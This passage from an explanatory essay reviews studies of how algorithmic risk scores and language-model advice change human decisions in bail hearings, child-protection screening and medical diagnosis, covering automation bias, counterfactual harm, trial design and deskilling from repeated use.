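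Economists studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall. The selective labels problem arises here too, because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the economists could compare judges with different release rates and extrapolate to estimate the outcomes for a hypothetical judge who released everyone below a given score.

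Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than random overrides would have. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for similar-looking defendants. They also resembled their colleagues in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to differ mainly in how they used facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the details of the charges or signs of mental illness.

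The weaker judges gave too much weight to weak predictors, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, though that arrest gave no information about the next defendant. In a survey, they placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges cared more about mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

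The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify which ones are good. The results also measure skill only by defendants' misconduct, the only thing the law allows these judges to consider, though they held for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. An override shows that the recommendation did not determine the judge's decision, but in this court it was usually weak evidence that the judge knew better.

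Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, had a similar freedom but used it differently. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Some teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal from home, but no recommendation, and they looked at the score only after an initial discussion.

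When the tool's score matched the decision caseworkers were leaning toward, they noted the match and moved on. They dismissed scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores useless. When a score conflicted with their view, they usually explained the conflict away, for example by saying that the tool lacked context or gave too much weight to old cases or to a parent's drinking. One team closed a report that scored 19, reasoning that the family's problems were in the past and the agency had already looked into them.

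The researchers found only two reports in which the score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to close an allegation of physical abuse and reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a sexual abuse report, a score of 20 led caseworkers to alert colleagues who already had an open case on the child. Statistically, higher scores did not make an investigation more likely. In another discussion, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would reverse their decision to close a report "because of the score". The prospect of being overruled can discourage a decision even when the score comes without a recommendation.

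It's not clear why a recommendation influenced judges in Kentucky so much while scores hardly influenced caseworkers in Douglas County. The judges decided alone, on the phone, in a few minutes, and the legislature backed the advice. The caseworkers spent about 12 minutes on a report, discussed it as a group, and had usually formed a view before they saw the score. The recordings also date from soon after the tool was introduced, and people who know they are on video may behave differently.

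A Douglas County team would probably have given the seven-year-old's score of 9 little weight and relied on the teacher's report. In the invented office, the manager's rule turned the same score into advice against an investigation, and nothing showed that 9 was near the middle of the tool's range.

### Wrong advice from a language model

Automation bias is following a system's advice against better evidence. Giving people bad advice is a useful way to test for this, but following bad advice is not always a sign of bias. A doctor who relies on a system that is usually right will sometimes make an error by following it, and may still do better overall than without it.

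*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which ran the older GPT-4o model. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

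According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 14 points lower. Their accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 18.3 points lower. AI-Rx attributes this gap to using AI, but both groups had AI advice. The trial shows that flawed advice led to worse answers than sound advice, even among physicians with training, but it doesn't show how many of the errors they would have made without AI advice.

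In a larger study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions before seeing answers from CORA, a system that uses a language model to search medical texts and cite them. They then judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

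In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these, or 65 percent. If the physicians had simply deferred to CORA, that figure would have been close to zero, so most were weighing the advice.

When CORA was wrong, physicians kept the right answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one citation supported CORA, compared with 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. When CORA was right, physicians who had started with a wrong answer switched to the correct one in 77 percent of cases with apparent support and 34 percent without. This suggests that the attention channel matters, because a citation gives a doctor something specific to look at and a reason to stop looking. But Chanda and colleagues did not assign the support at random, and a physician who already had doubts may have been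 more willing to see support in a citation.

Explaining a recommendation does not reliably protect people from its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

### Agreement is not influence

A person who agrees with a recommendation might have made the same choice without it, so how often people agree with a tool isn't a reliable measure of its influence. To identify that influence, it helps to list what a worker would do with a given report under each kind of advice, including none. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) sorts the possible responses into four types. Each type describes a person's response in one case, so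 the same worker can comply on one report and ignore the advice on the next.

| Response type | Advised to close | No advice | Advised to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Closes | Closes | Closes |
| Ignore | Investigates | Investigates | Investigates |
| Comply | Closes | Closes | Investigates |
| Comply | Closes | Investigates | Investigates |
| Defy | Investigates | Closes | Closes |
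| Defy | Investigates | Investigates | Closes |
| Change | Investigates | Closes | Investigates |
| Change | Closes | Investigates | Closes |

If the screen advises the worker to close the seven-year-old's report and she closes it, her response fits four of the eight rows. In the first and third rows, she would have closed it without advice too. In the fourth and eighth, she closed it because of the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess set aside the defy and change responses because they assume that advice can only push a person toward what it recommends. The remaining responses depend on what the person would choose without advice and whether she complies when she gets it.

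Their experiment shows how misleading agreement can be. In it, 1,083 people online each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type. Participants also knew that all the engineering applicants were good, but only some of the sales and communications applicants were. People made the right decision 69.5 percent of the time without advice and 76.2 percent of the time with advice from the algorithm that was most accurate by itself. That algorithm could achieve about the same accuracy alone.

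Another algorithm ignored the engineers, on the assumption that people would judge them correctly without help, and gave the best advice for the other applicants. Participants who used it were right 81.6 percent of the time. They departed from its advice in 25.6 percent of decisions, compared with 19.7 percent for the other algorithm, so the tool people agreed with more often led to worse decisions.

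In the invented office, the worker agrees with the tool on 80 of the 100 reports before she sees its advice. Suppose that with the advice on her screen, she picks 25 of the flagged reports and five of the others.

| | Investigates, of 30 flagged | Investigates, of 70 not flagged | Total investigations | Agrees with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 20 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| With advice | 25 | 5 | 30 | 90 |

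Her choices match the advice 90 percent of the time, but the advice changed only ten of them, assuming it never led her to choose the opposite of what it recommended. Those ten changes would not show up in the total number of investigations, which is 30 with or without the advice.

To measure influence, the office has to compare choices made with and without the advice. It can show the advice on a random selection of reports, as Grimon and Mills did with scores, and record what the tool would have recommended on the rest. It should then compare the groups separately for flagged and unflagged reports, so that changes in opposite directions do not cancel out.

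Chanda and colleagues asked people to decide before and after seeing the advice, so they could see which individual answers changed. But some people change their minds whenever they take a second look, so this design needs a group that reconsiders without advice. People may also be more reluctant to change an answer they have already committed to. The GPT-4o trial gave some people right advice and others wrong advice, which shows whether the content matters, but not what people would have done alone.

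Even the choice a person makes without advice has to be defined carefully. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a worker whose office has a tool, but who gets no advice on one report, may decide differently from a worker who has never had a tool. If the tool gives no advice only when its prediction is uncertain, the worker can infer that uncertainty from the missing advice. Withholding advice at random avoids this problem.

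Such a comparison would also help estimate the chance that the advice changed the worker's choice about the seven-year-old. In the table, the worker closes 65 of the 70 unflagged reports when she sees the advice, and she would have closed 60 of them without it. If the child's report were typical of the 65, the chance that the advice changed her choice would be one in 13. The chance was probably higher, because a worker with only the teacher's description would have been more likely than usual to send someone.

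## How an algorithm changes the effect of a person's decision

If the advice on the screen leads the worker to close a report she would otherwise have opened, one family loses a visit. The office makes 30 visits a week regardless, so another family gains one. An algorithm that redirects decisions this way changes their overall effect through selection. It changes which cases get which decisions, but not the effect of a given decision on a given case. An algorithm can also work through modification, where the same decision about the same case has a different effect because the algorithm's output reaches someone besides the person deciding.

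Modification can improve or worsen results even if people make the same choices as before, whereas selection improves results only if people pick better cases. A manager who confuses the two will therefore credit or blame the wrong people.

### The same visits to different families

In a hypothetical week, 10 of the 100 reported children will be injured unless the office investigates their families, which always prevents the injury. Without the tool, the workers investigate 30 families and prevent five of the ten injuries. When they see the tool's output, they still investigate 30 families, but five of the families are different, and they prevent seven of the ten injuries.

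| Families | Number | Children who will suffer an injury without a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Visited with or without the tool | 25 | 4 |
| Visited only with the tool | 5 | 3 |
| Visited only without the tool | 5 | 1 |
| Visited in neither case | 65 | 2 |

With the tool, injuries fall from five to three, and the average effect of an investigation among the visited families rises from 5/30 of an injury prevented to 7/30. But the effect of visiting any particular family does not change. A visit prevents one injury if the child is one of the ten, and none if the child is one of the other 90. If the office had the staff to visit all 100 families, it would prevent ten injuries with or without the tool.

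The whole gain comes from the five visits that moved from some families to others. These visits prevent three injuries in the families that gained them and would have prevented one in the families that lost them, so the move prevents two more injuries overall. Even a very accurate tool therefore prevents no additional injuries through its choice of families if it only confirms the visits that workers would have made anyway. It does harm if the families that lose visits would have benefited more than the families that gain them.

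The families at highest risk are not necessarily the ones with the most to gain from an investigation. A family with the highest score may already have a caseworker calling every week, so another investigation may add little. The example assumes that a visit always works, which hides this difference, but the difference matters a good deal in real offices.

### The child who lost a visit

One of the three children injured in the week with the tool, possibly the seven-year-old, would have been safe without it. This is counterfactual harm, in which a person using an algorithm gets a worse result in a particular case than they would have gotten alone.

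The totals of five injuries without the tool and three with it do not show whether the tool harmed any child, just as averages could not show what caused one child's injury. With the tool, the workers might have visited all five of the children they reach alone and two more, in which case the tool harmed nobody. Or they might have visited only two of those five and five others, in which case three children lost a visit that would have protected them.

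Sometimes the same person can decide both before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. When dermatology physicians did this with a language model's answer, about 3 percent of their decisions changed from right to wrong. A child-protection office could likewise record each worker's choice before and after she sees the advice. The office would then know which visits the advice had added or removed, but not which of the removed visits would have prevented an injury.

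Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define this harm for tools that shorten a list of possible answers and require the person to choose from what remains. A doctor might have ten skin conditions to choose from and see only three of them on the screen. For each case, the definition compares the answer an expert gives alone with the answer the same expert would have given with the tool:

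harm = max{0, [right alone] − [right with the tool]}

Each bracket equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Harm is therefore possible only in cases that the expert would get right without help. The definition uses the unaided expert as the baseline, and a different baseline would count different cases as harm.

A shorter list of possible conditions helps a doctor who would have been tempted by one of those removed. But if the right condition is removed, even a doctor who would have recognised it at once is certain to make a mistake. Shortening the list can thus raise both average accuracy and the number of patients who would have been better off without the tool. Straitouri and colleagues found this trade-off between accuracy and counterfactual harm when they tested their method on people's answers from two earlier studies. Their method lets a designer set the most harm that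 is acceptable, such as one case in 50, and then finds list lengths that keep average harm below that limit.

Before anyone uses a tool that shortens an expert's list of possible answers, its designer needs an assumption to estimate the harm it will do. The strong version is that shortening the list never makes a person fail who would otherwise have succeeded, as long as the right answer stays on it. Harm then occurs exactly when the expert would be right alone and the right answer is missing from the list, so the designer can count those cases from experts' unaided answers. No experiment can check this assumption, because it concerns what one person would have done in two versions of the same case.

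A weaker version of the assumption is only that a shorter list containing the right answer does not lower the share of people who find it. An experiment can check this version, but it gives a range for the number of cases harmed instead of a single figure. In an invented set of 100 cases, experts alone are right in 70, and the list leaves out the right answer in four of those. They are wrong in the other 30, and the list includes the right answer in 24 of those. Under the strong assumption, the tool harms four cases. Under the weaker one, it harms between four and 28, because when the list includes the right answer, it could help as many as 24 experts find it and confuse an equal number without lowering the share who are right.

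In the child-protection office, the trade-off comes from the limit on visits. If the workers kept all 30 of their own choices and added the five families the tool brought to their attention, they would reach eight of the ten children, and no family would lose a visit. That would require 35 investigations, with an average effect of 8/35, slightly lower than 7/30, although the office would prevent more injuries. With staff for only 30, the manager can help the three children who gain from using the tool only by accepting that one other child loses.

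### When the output reaches someone else

Hospitals often send an alert to more than one person. In a hypothetical hospital, software estimates which patients have a dangerous infection and alerts a doctor, who decides whether to start treatment. On some wards the software also alerts the nurses, who then check the patient more often.

| | Risk of death, no treatment | Risk of death, treatment | What the doctor's choice is worth |
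|---|---|---|---|
| No alert to the ward | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Alert to the ward | 14% | 9% | 5 points |

The drug, the doctor and the patients are the same in both rows. But nurses on the alerted wards check on patients more often and rescue some of those the doctor leaves untreated, so the doctor's choice makes half as much difference. Patients on these wards are better off whichever way the doctor decides, and a wrong decision leads to fewer deaths.

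An algorithm can also increase the effect of a person's decision. If the alert brought the drug to the bedside an hour sooner and did nothing for untreated patients, the risk with treatment might fall to 6 percent while the risk without it stayed at 20 percent. Deciding to treat would then lower the risk by 14 percentage points.

To write this down, the outcome has to depend on provision as well as on the decision. Y(z, d) is the outcome when provision is z and the decision is d, so Y(1, 0) is what happens to an untreated patient whose ward got the alert. In the hospital, the doctor's choice H is also the decision, and the effect of providing the output has two parts:

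Y(1, H(1)) − Y(0, H(0)) = [Y(1, H(1)) − Y(1, H(0))] + [Y(1, H(0)) − Y(0, H(0))]

The first bracket is the effect of the doctor choosing differently. The second is the effect the output would have had even if the doctor's choice had stayed the same. Suppose the doctor treats a patient only because of the software, and the patient's risk falls by 11 points, from 20 percent to 9. The nurses' extra checks account for 6 of these points, since they would have lowered the risk to 14 percent without treatment. The treatment accounts for the other 5, so attributing all 11 to the doctor's changed decision would make its effect look more than twice as large as it is.

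Child-protection investigators who knew the scores might likewise search a home more carefully if the family scored 19 than if it scored 9, so Allegheny County and the Colorado agency withhold the scores from investigators.

The earlier formula for a tool's effect assumed that modification does not occur. In the bail trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, this assumption rests on a single-blind design, in which the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge saw a recommendation. Formally, Y(0, d) = Y(1, d) for either decision d, which makes the second bracket zero. The data cannot confirm this, so its justification has to come from how the trial was run. Even if the arrested person doesn't know, the assumption fails if anyone besides the judge learns of the recommendation and treats the person differently as a result.

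A hospital needs more than one kind of alert to measure both effects. It could randomly assign each patient to one of four groups, sending the algorithm's output to the doctor alone, the ward alone, both or neither. Comparing the groups would show how much of the gain depended on the doctor.

### Comparing error rates that nobody knows

Even if the tool does not change the effects of workers' decisions, a manager who wants to know whether it makes workers more accurate faces the selective labels problem. The office learns which reports it was wrong to close, but it cannot count its needless visits, so it cannot calculate its total error rate with or without the tool.

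The office can calculate the difference between the two rates by showing the output on a random half of the reports. Here are the invented numbers again, as the office would see them.

| Per 100 reports | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, and the child suffers an injury | 5 | 3 |
| Closed, and the child stays safe | 65 | 67 |
| Investigated, and the visit was necessary | unknown | unknown |
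| Investigated, and the visit was needless | unknown | unknown |

Because chance decided which reports came with the tool's output, both columns should contain the same number of children who would stay safe without a visit. Workers either close the report on such a child or make a needless visit. With the tool, they close two more of these reports, so they must have made two fewer needless visits. They also miss two fewer injuries, for a total of four fewer errors per 100 reports.

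The actual number of errors depends on something the office doesn't know. If ten children in each column would suffer an injury without a visit, the workers make 30 errors without the tool and 26 with it. If the number is 20, they make 20 errors and 16. The difference is four in either case. In symbols, if p₀₁(z) is the share of cases in which the person would have been safe and the office acted anyway, and p₀₀(z) is the share in which the person was safe and the office did nothing, then

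p₀₁(1) − p₀₁(0) = p₀₀(0) − p₀₀(1)

and the office can observe everything on the right.

Managers can weight the two kinds of error differently. If a missed injury is nine times as bad as a needless visit, the tool reduces the loss by 2 × 9 + 2 = 20 units. Here the tool is better whatever the weights, because it makes both kinds of error rarer. The weights matter when a tool makes people more cautious, so that there are fewer missed injuries but more needless visits. For such cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the weights for which the evidence supports showing the output, those for which it supports withholding it, and those for which it is inconclusive.

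If modification occurs but the analyst assumes it doesn't, this calculation can credit doctors with fewer errors even though their decisions haven't changed. In the hospital example, suppose that each group has 1,000 patients and that doctors treat the same 300 patients with or without the alert. Of the 700 untreated patients, 140 die without an alert to the ward and 98 die with one, because the nurses lower these patients' risk. The analyst sees 42 fewer untreated patients die and 42 more survive, concludes from the extra survivors that doctors also gave 42 fewer needless treatments, and reports 84 fewer errors.

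Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge another limit. The method evaluates a decision only by what would have happened if the office had done nothing. A visit to a child who will be injured regardless therefore counts as correct, so a tool could raise workers' measured accuracy by sending them to families they cannot help. An earlier version of the paper divides people into three groups: preventable cases, who are harmed only if no one acts; risky cases, who are harmed whether or not anyone acts; and safe cases, who are not harmed either way. Distinguishing preventable cases from risky ones requires assumptions beyond randomisation.

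### A bail trial with one judge

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment at real first hearings. In randomly selected cases, the judge received its scores and recommendation. In the rest, the judge decided without them, but the researchers still calculated what the recommendation would have been. The analysis covers 1,891 cases and uses only first arrests, to reduce the chance that a recommendation in one case influenced the decision in another.

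The judge's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases where the judge did not see it and 75.5 percent of cases where the judge did. The judge would have agreed with most recommendations anyway, and seeing them increased agreement by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Ben-Michael and colleagues' published counts also show where the change occurred.

| Recommendation | Cash bail, recommendation unseen | Cash bail, recommendation seen |
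|---|---|---|
| Release on a signature | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The overall rate of cash bail barely changed. The recommendations shifted cash bail toward the people for whom the assessment advised it and away from the others, which is the pattern that selection produces. In the invented office such a shift prevented injuries, but in Dane County the judge made the same share of wrong decisions with and without the recommendation, whether the researchers looked at missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

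They also asked how well the assessment would have done by itself, although it did not decide any case in the trial alone. The answer depends on the cases where the judge and the recommendation disagreed. Among the cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge released 195 people on a signature when the assessment advised cash bail, and their later conduct shows whether the judge's decision or the recommendation was right. The judge also required cash bail from 89 people whom the assessment would have released, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released on a signature.

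Even if the assessment was right about all 89, it would match the judge's error rate only if at least 53 of the 195 people released against its advice (slightly more than one in four) had gone on to misbehave. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the randomisation to narrow the range of possible answers further. For missed court dates and new violent crimes, the algorithm alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its recommendation. In particular, it would have required cash from more people who would have behaved well without having to pay. A large language model they tried in the judge's place also did worse, but that test dates from 2024 or earlier and is weak evidence about current models.

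The recommendation was less accurate than the judge, so it isn't surprising that following it a little more often brought no gain. But as Grimon and Mills point out, the trial evaluated only one judge. Another judge might have ignored the recommendations completely, or made enough mistakes alone to benefit from them. In the mid-Atlantic court where economists compared 62 judges with a different algorithm, about one in ten beat the algorithm when they overrode it, and the Dane County judge may resemble those few. Ben-Michael and colleagues also used interim data, and they present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

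A bail decision also only partly determines who is free. Some people given cash bail pay it and go home the same day, and some given a signature bond stay in jail because the immigration authorities want them. This reduces the decision's effect on who misses court, however accurately the judge decides.

### Fewer injuries with the same number of investigations

Grimon and Mills measured what happened to the 4,681 children in their Colorado trial, who appeared on 2,832 reports, by linking them to statewide hospital records. Teams with access to the scores wrote them down in at least 73 percent of discussions. The results compare all the children whose teams had access with all those whose teams did not, so they include discussions in which a team had access to the scores but did not look at them.

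Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or 0.034 fewer per child from a base of 0.166. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about seven times in 100 (p = 0.068), so the injury result alone is suggestive at best. Stronger evidence comes from an index that combines injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit that doctors associate with abuse or neglect, such as avoidable emergency visits and visits for drug exposure. All six kinds of visit fell, and the index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a tenth of the gap between children whom the agency removed from home and children whom it did not.

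Access to the scores did not change the number of investigations. The teams also did not investigate more children with high scores. The chance of an investigation barely varied with the score, both before and after the teams had access. It might therefore seem that the tool did nothing and that injuries fell by luck.

Grimon and Mills tested that by looking at the children whom the teams did not investigate. The agency did not visit these families, so a visit cannot explain any later difference in harm. When the scores were available, harm in these children's hospital records was 0.06 standard deviations lower, because the teams were better at recognising families they could safely leave alone. The teams were also better at choosing whom to visit. Investigators found a recent injury on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent without the scores. The investigators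 did not see the scores, so it is unlikely that they found more injuries because they looked harder.

The fall in total harm also means that the investigations, or the help that followed them, must have prevented some harm, and prevented more when the teams made better choices about which children to visit. Randomisation gave both groups the same amount of potential harm on average. If investigations did nothing, changing which children were visited could not have lowered the total, and a fall of 0.06 among the 70 percent of children not visited would have come with a rise of about 0.14 among the 30 percent visited.

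Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by saving workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which freed them to ask what had changed. When scores were available, the teams' notes mentioned siblings and custody somewhat more often, and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" more often. The improvement did not come from obeying the score, and almost all of it was in complicated cases, such as those in which the notes recorded uncertainty.

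They also suggest that the teams chose cases by the likely effect of a visit rather than the level of risk. In the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest score, and another visit to them may have added little. A rule that followed the scores would still send investigators to those children.

Grimon and Mills compared the teams with a rule that would have investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They favoured the rule by assuming that families it would not have selected, but the teams visited, would have done equally well without the visit. Under realistic assumptions, the teams with scores still did at least as well as the rule, although the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The benefit of a binding rule also depends on what the people who must follow it already know. Requiring an investigation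 for the top score of 20 would have looked much more useful before the teams had the tool. Among children with that score whom the teams did not investigate, harm was about 0.6 standard deviations above average when the scores were hidden, and only 0.1 above when they were visible.

This evidence has several limits. The hospital data ended in June 2022, so they cover only a few months for the children who entered the study last. The tool did not detectably change how often people reported the same children again. In an office with a fixed number of investigators, better service for one group could also mean worse service for the other. Grimon and Mills found no sign of that, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

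### More action at the top of the scale

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested a similar idea in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where staff used the risk scores differently. Their trial covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and those with access to the scores saw them next to the usual case records.

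Foster-care placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk and hardly changed for the rest. People also made fewer new reports of maltreatment about the children whose supervisors had the score. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

In Northampton, high scores led to more action, as most people expect of a risk score. In Colorado, the amount of action stayed the same and high scorers got no more of it. The outcome measures also differ, and Northampton's is harder to interpret. A child in foster care no longer lives with the family that the earlier reports were about, so a fall in new reports could partly reflect the removals. Grimon and Mills also found that reports are a noisy measure of harm. In their trial, new reports from the police fell by 12.5 percent and those from schools rose by 7.6 percent, but neither change was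 statistically significant.

Modification may also have played a part in Northampton. In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron describes the score as a nudge for "the supervisor and the worker" to pay particular attention to a family, without telling them what to do. A caseworker who pays more attention may conduct the same investigation differently, for example by talking to more relatives, returning sooner, or noticing that a child has stopped going to school. The formal decision would be the same as without the score, but the investigation would achieve more. A trial that randomises only whether the supervisor sees the score cannot separate this effect from that of choosing better cases to investigate, because showing the supervisor the score can cause both.

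A third trial, in Douglas County, Colorado, used a tool from the same group of developers. Eiermann and colleagues argue that caseworkers' habit of discounting scores they disagreed with limits what such a tool can do. The county's wider trial could not show whether children fared better. According to Grimon and Mills, its evaluators found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but the pandemic disrupted the work. The county also assigned the tool to teams by day instead of to families, so a child reported twice could fall into both groups.

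| Place | Who saw the output | Change in decisions | Change in outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | One judge, with a recommendation | Cash bail shifted toward those for whom the assessment advised it, at the same overall rate | No gain in accuracy |
| Colorado (Grimon and Mills) | Teams, with a score only | Same number of investigations, to children in more danger but not with higher scores | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment |
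| Northampton County | Supervisors, with a score only | More placements and services at the highest scores | Fewer new reports |
| Douglas County | Teams, with a score only | Few changes in the recorded meetings | Too little data to tell |

The tools predict much the same thing in all three child-protection agencies, so the agencies' results must differ largely because of who saw the scores, what else those people knew, and what they could do about a family at risk.

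## What changes when people use an algorithm repeatedly

Most of the trials described so far treated each case as separate from earlier ones. But the worker in the invented office had read thousands of reports before the one about the seven-year-old. If she had the tool for all of them, she may have learned to trust it, to ignore it, or to stop checking the things it usually covers. Those habits would affect her choice even on a day when the screen shows no advice.

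### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each comparing how the same people would do at the same moment under two different histories of using a tool. In an invented example, an office bought its tool a year ago. This week, its workers would make errors on 10 percent of reports if they had never had the tool, 7 percent if they had first got it this week, 9 percent if they had used it all year, and 13 percent if they had used it all year and then lost it this week.

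| Effect | Comparison | Change in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always used it, against never used it | 9 − 10 = −1 |
| Immediate | First use, against never used it | 7 − 10 = −3 |
| Habituation | Always used it, against first use | 9 − 7 = +2 |
| Skilling | Always used it and then lost it, against never used it | 13 − 10 = +3 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects (−1 = −3 + 2), because the 7 percent error rate at first use cancels out. The tool prevents three errors per 100 reports at first, but the habits workers form over the year add two. The skilling effect is not part of this sum. In the example it is a loss of skill, but it could be a gain if the tool taught workers something they kept.

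A manager who measured the tool's value by switching it off for a week would overestimate it. Errors would rise from 9 to 13 percent, which suggests that the tool prevents four errors per 100 reports. But the error rate would be 10 percent in an office that never bought the tool, so the tool prevents only one. The workers would not make the other three errors if they had never used the tool.

Wang and Baiocchi suggest different remedies depending on how a tool's effect changes with use. If the tool does harm at first but people improve with use, they recommend realistic training before anyone uses it on real cases. If it helps at first but the benefit then shrinks, they suggest refresher training, or showing advice only where people are likely to find it useful. The benefit can shrink because people come to follow every recommendation, or because they get tired of bad ones and stop reading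 the advice. It's impossible to tell which from error rates alone, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing the users.

A tool's effect can also change for reasons other than habit. In the invented office, the tool might have cut the error rate from 11 to 7 percent in its first week but now cut it by only one percentage point. Habituation accounts for two of the three lost points. The third is a drop in the tool's immediate effect from four points to three, perhaps because the workers became more experienced or the office began to receive different kinds of report.

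Habits formed while using a tool persist, so H(0) for the seven-year-old's report also depends on whether the office had never had a tool or had one whose screen was blank only that morning.

### Why randomising case by case misleads

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials that each included people who used a tool more than once. Only 51 examined whether the tool's effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the tool was removed. The count is approximate because an AI research tool, Elicit, found and screened the papers and extracted the data. The one human reviewer corrected 36 of its answers on this point.

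In 52 of the trials, people saw the output on a randomly chosen set of their cases, so nobody in these trials always or never used the tool. Suppose habits grow in proportion to use, so that workers who see the output on half their reports develop half the habituation and skilling effects of constant use. They would make errors on 8 percent of reports with the output and 11.5 percent without it. The trial would show a gain of 3.5 points, but the gain from always using the tool instead of never using it is one point.

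The bias can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi calculated it for three simple models of behaviour, none of which includes a loss of skill. In the first, people agree with the tool more often the more they have used it. If the tool is right 80 percent of the time, and constant use would eventually raise agreement by 20 percentage points, a long trial that shows the output in half the cases understates the gain in accuracy by six percentage points (0.5 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) × 0.2). In the second, each wrong recommendation makes people less willing to follow later ones. The trial overstates the gain because its participants see fewer wrong recommendations than constant users would. This error is largest for a tool that is right 75 percent of the time, since people see fewer mistakes from a more accurate tool and lose less by ignoring a less accurate one. In the third, people learn which recommendations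 to trust, and the trial understates the gain.

The Colorado teams and the Dane County judge had mixed histories of this kind. An earlier analysis of the Dane County data found no carry-over between cases, but the test may have been too weak to detect it.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead of cases, in what they call a stepped double wedge design. Some people have the tool throughout the trial, some never have it, and the rest either gain or lose it on staggered dates. So after the first period, the trial always includes all four kinds of user from the invented example, and comparing them gives the four effects.

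This design needs many participants. In simulations where people agreed with the tool more and more, the design estimated the global effect better than case-by-case randomisation only with more than about 175 decision-makers if earlier use had a strong influence. If the influence was weak, it needed more than about 3,700. The median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers. But case-by-case randomisation can't estimate the other three effects without further assumptions, however many people take part. If colleagues influence each other's opinion of a tool, as they probably would in a child-protection team, a trial may have to randomise whole offices.

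### Doctors who went back to working without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. Each of the 19 doctors had carried out more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

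In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. In the three months after, on days without the software, they did so in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 percent. This six-point fall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. On days with the software, the rate was 25.3 percent.

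If the fall is a skilling effect, these doctors resemble the workers whose manager switched off the tool for a week. The software looks useful when we compare days with and without it, but the doctors found at least as many adenomas before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials of AI in colonoscopy may have exaggerated its benefit in the same way, because the doctors in the control groups had also been using AI.

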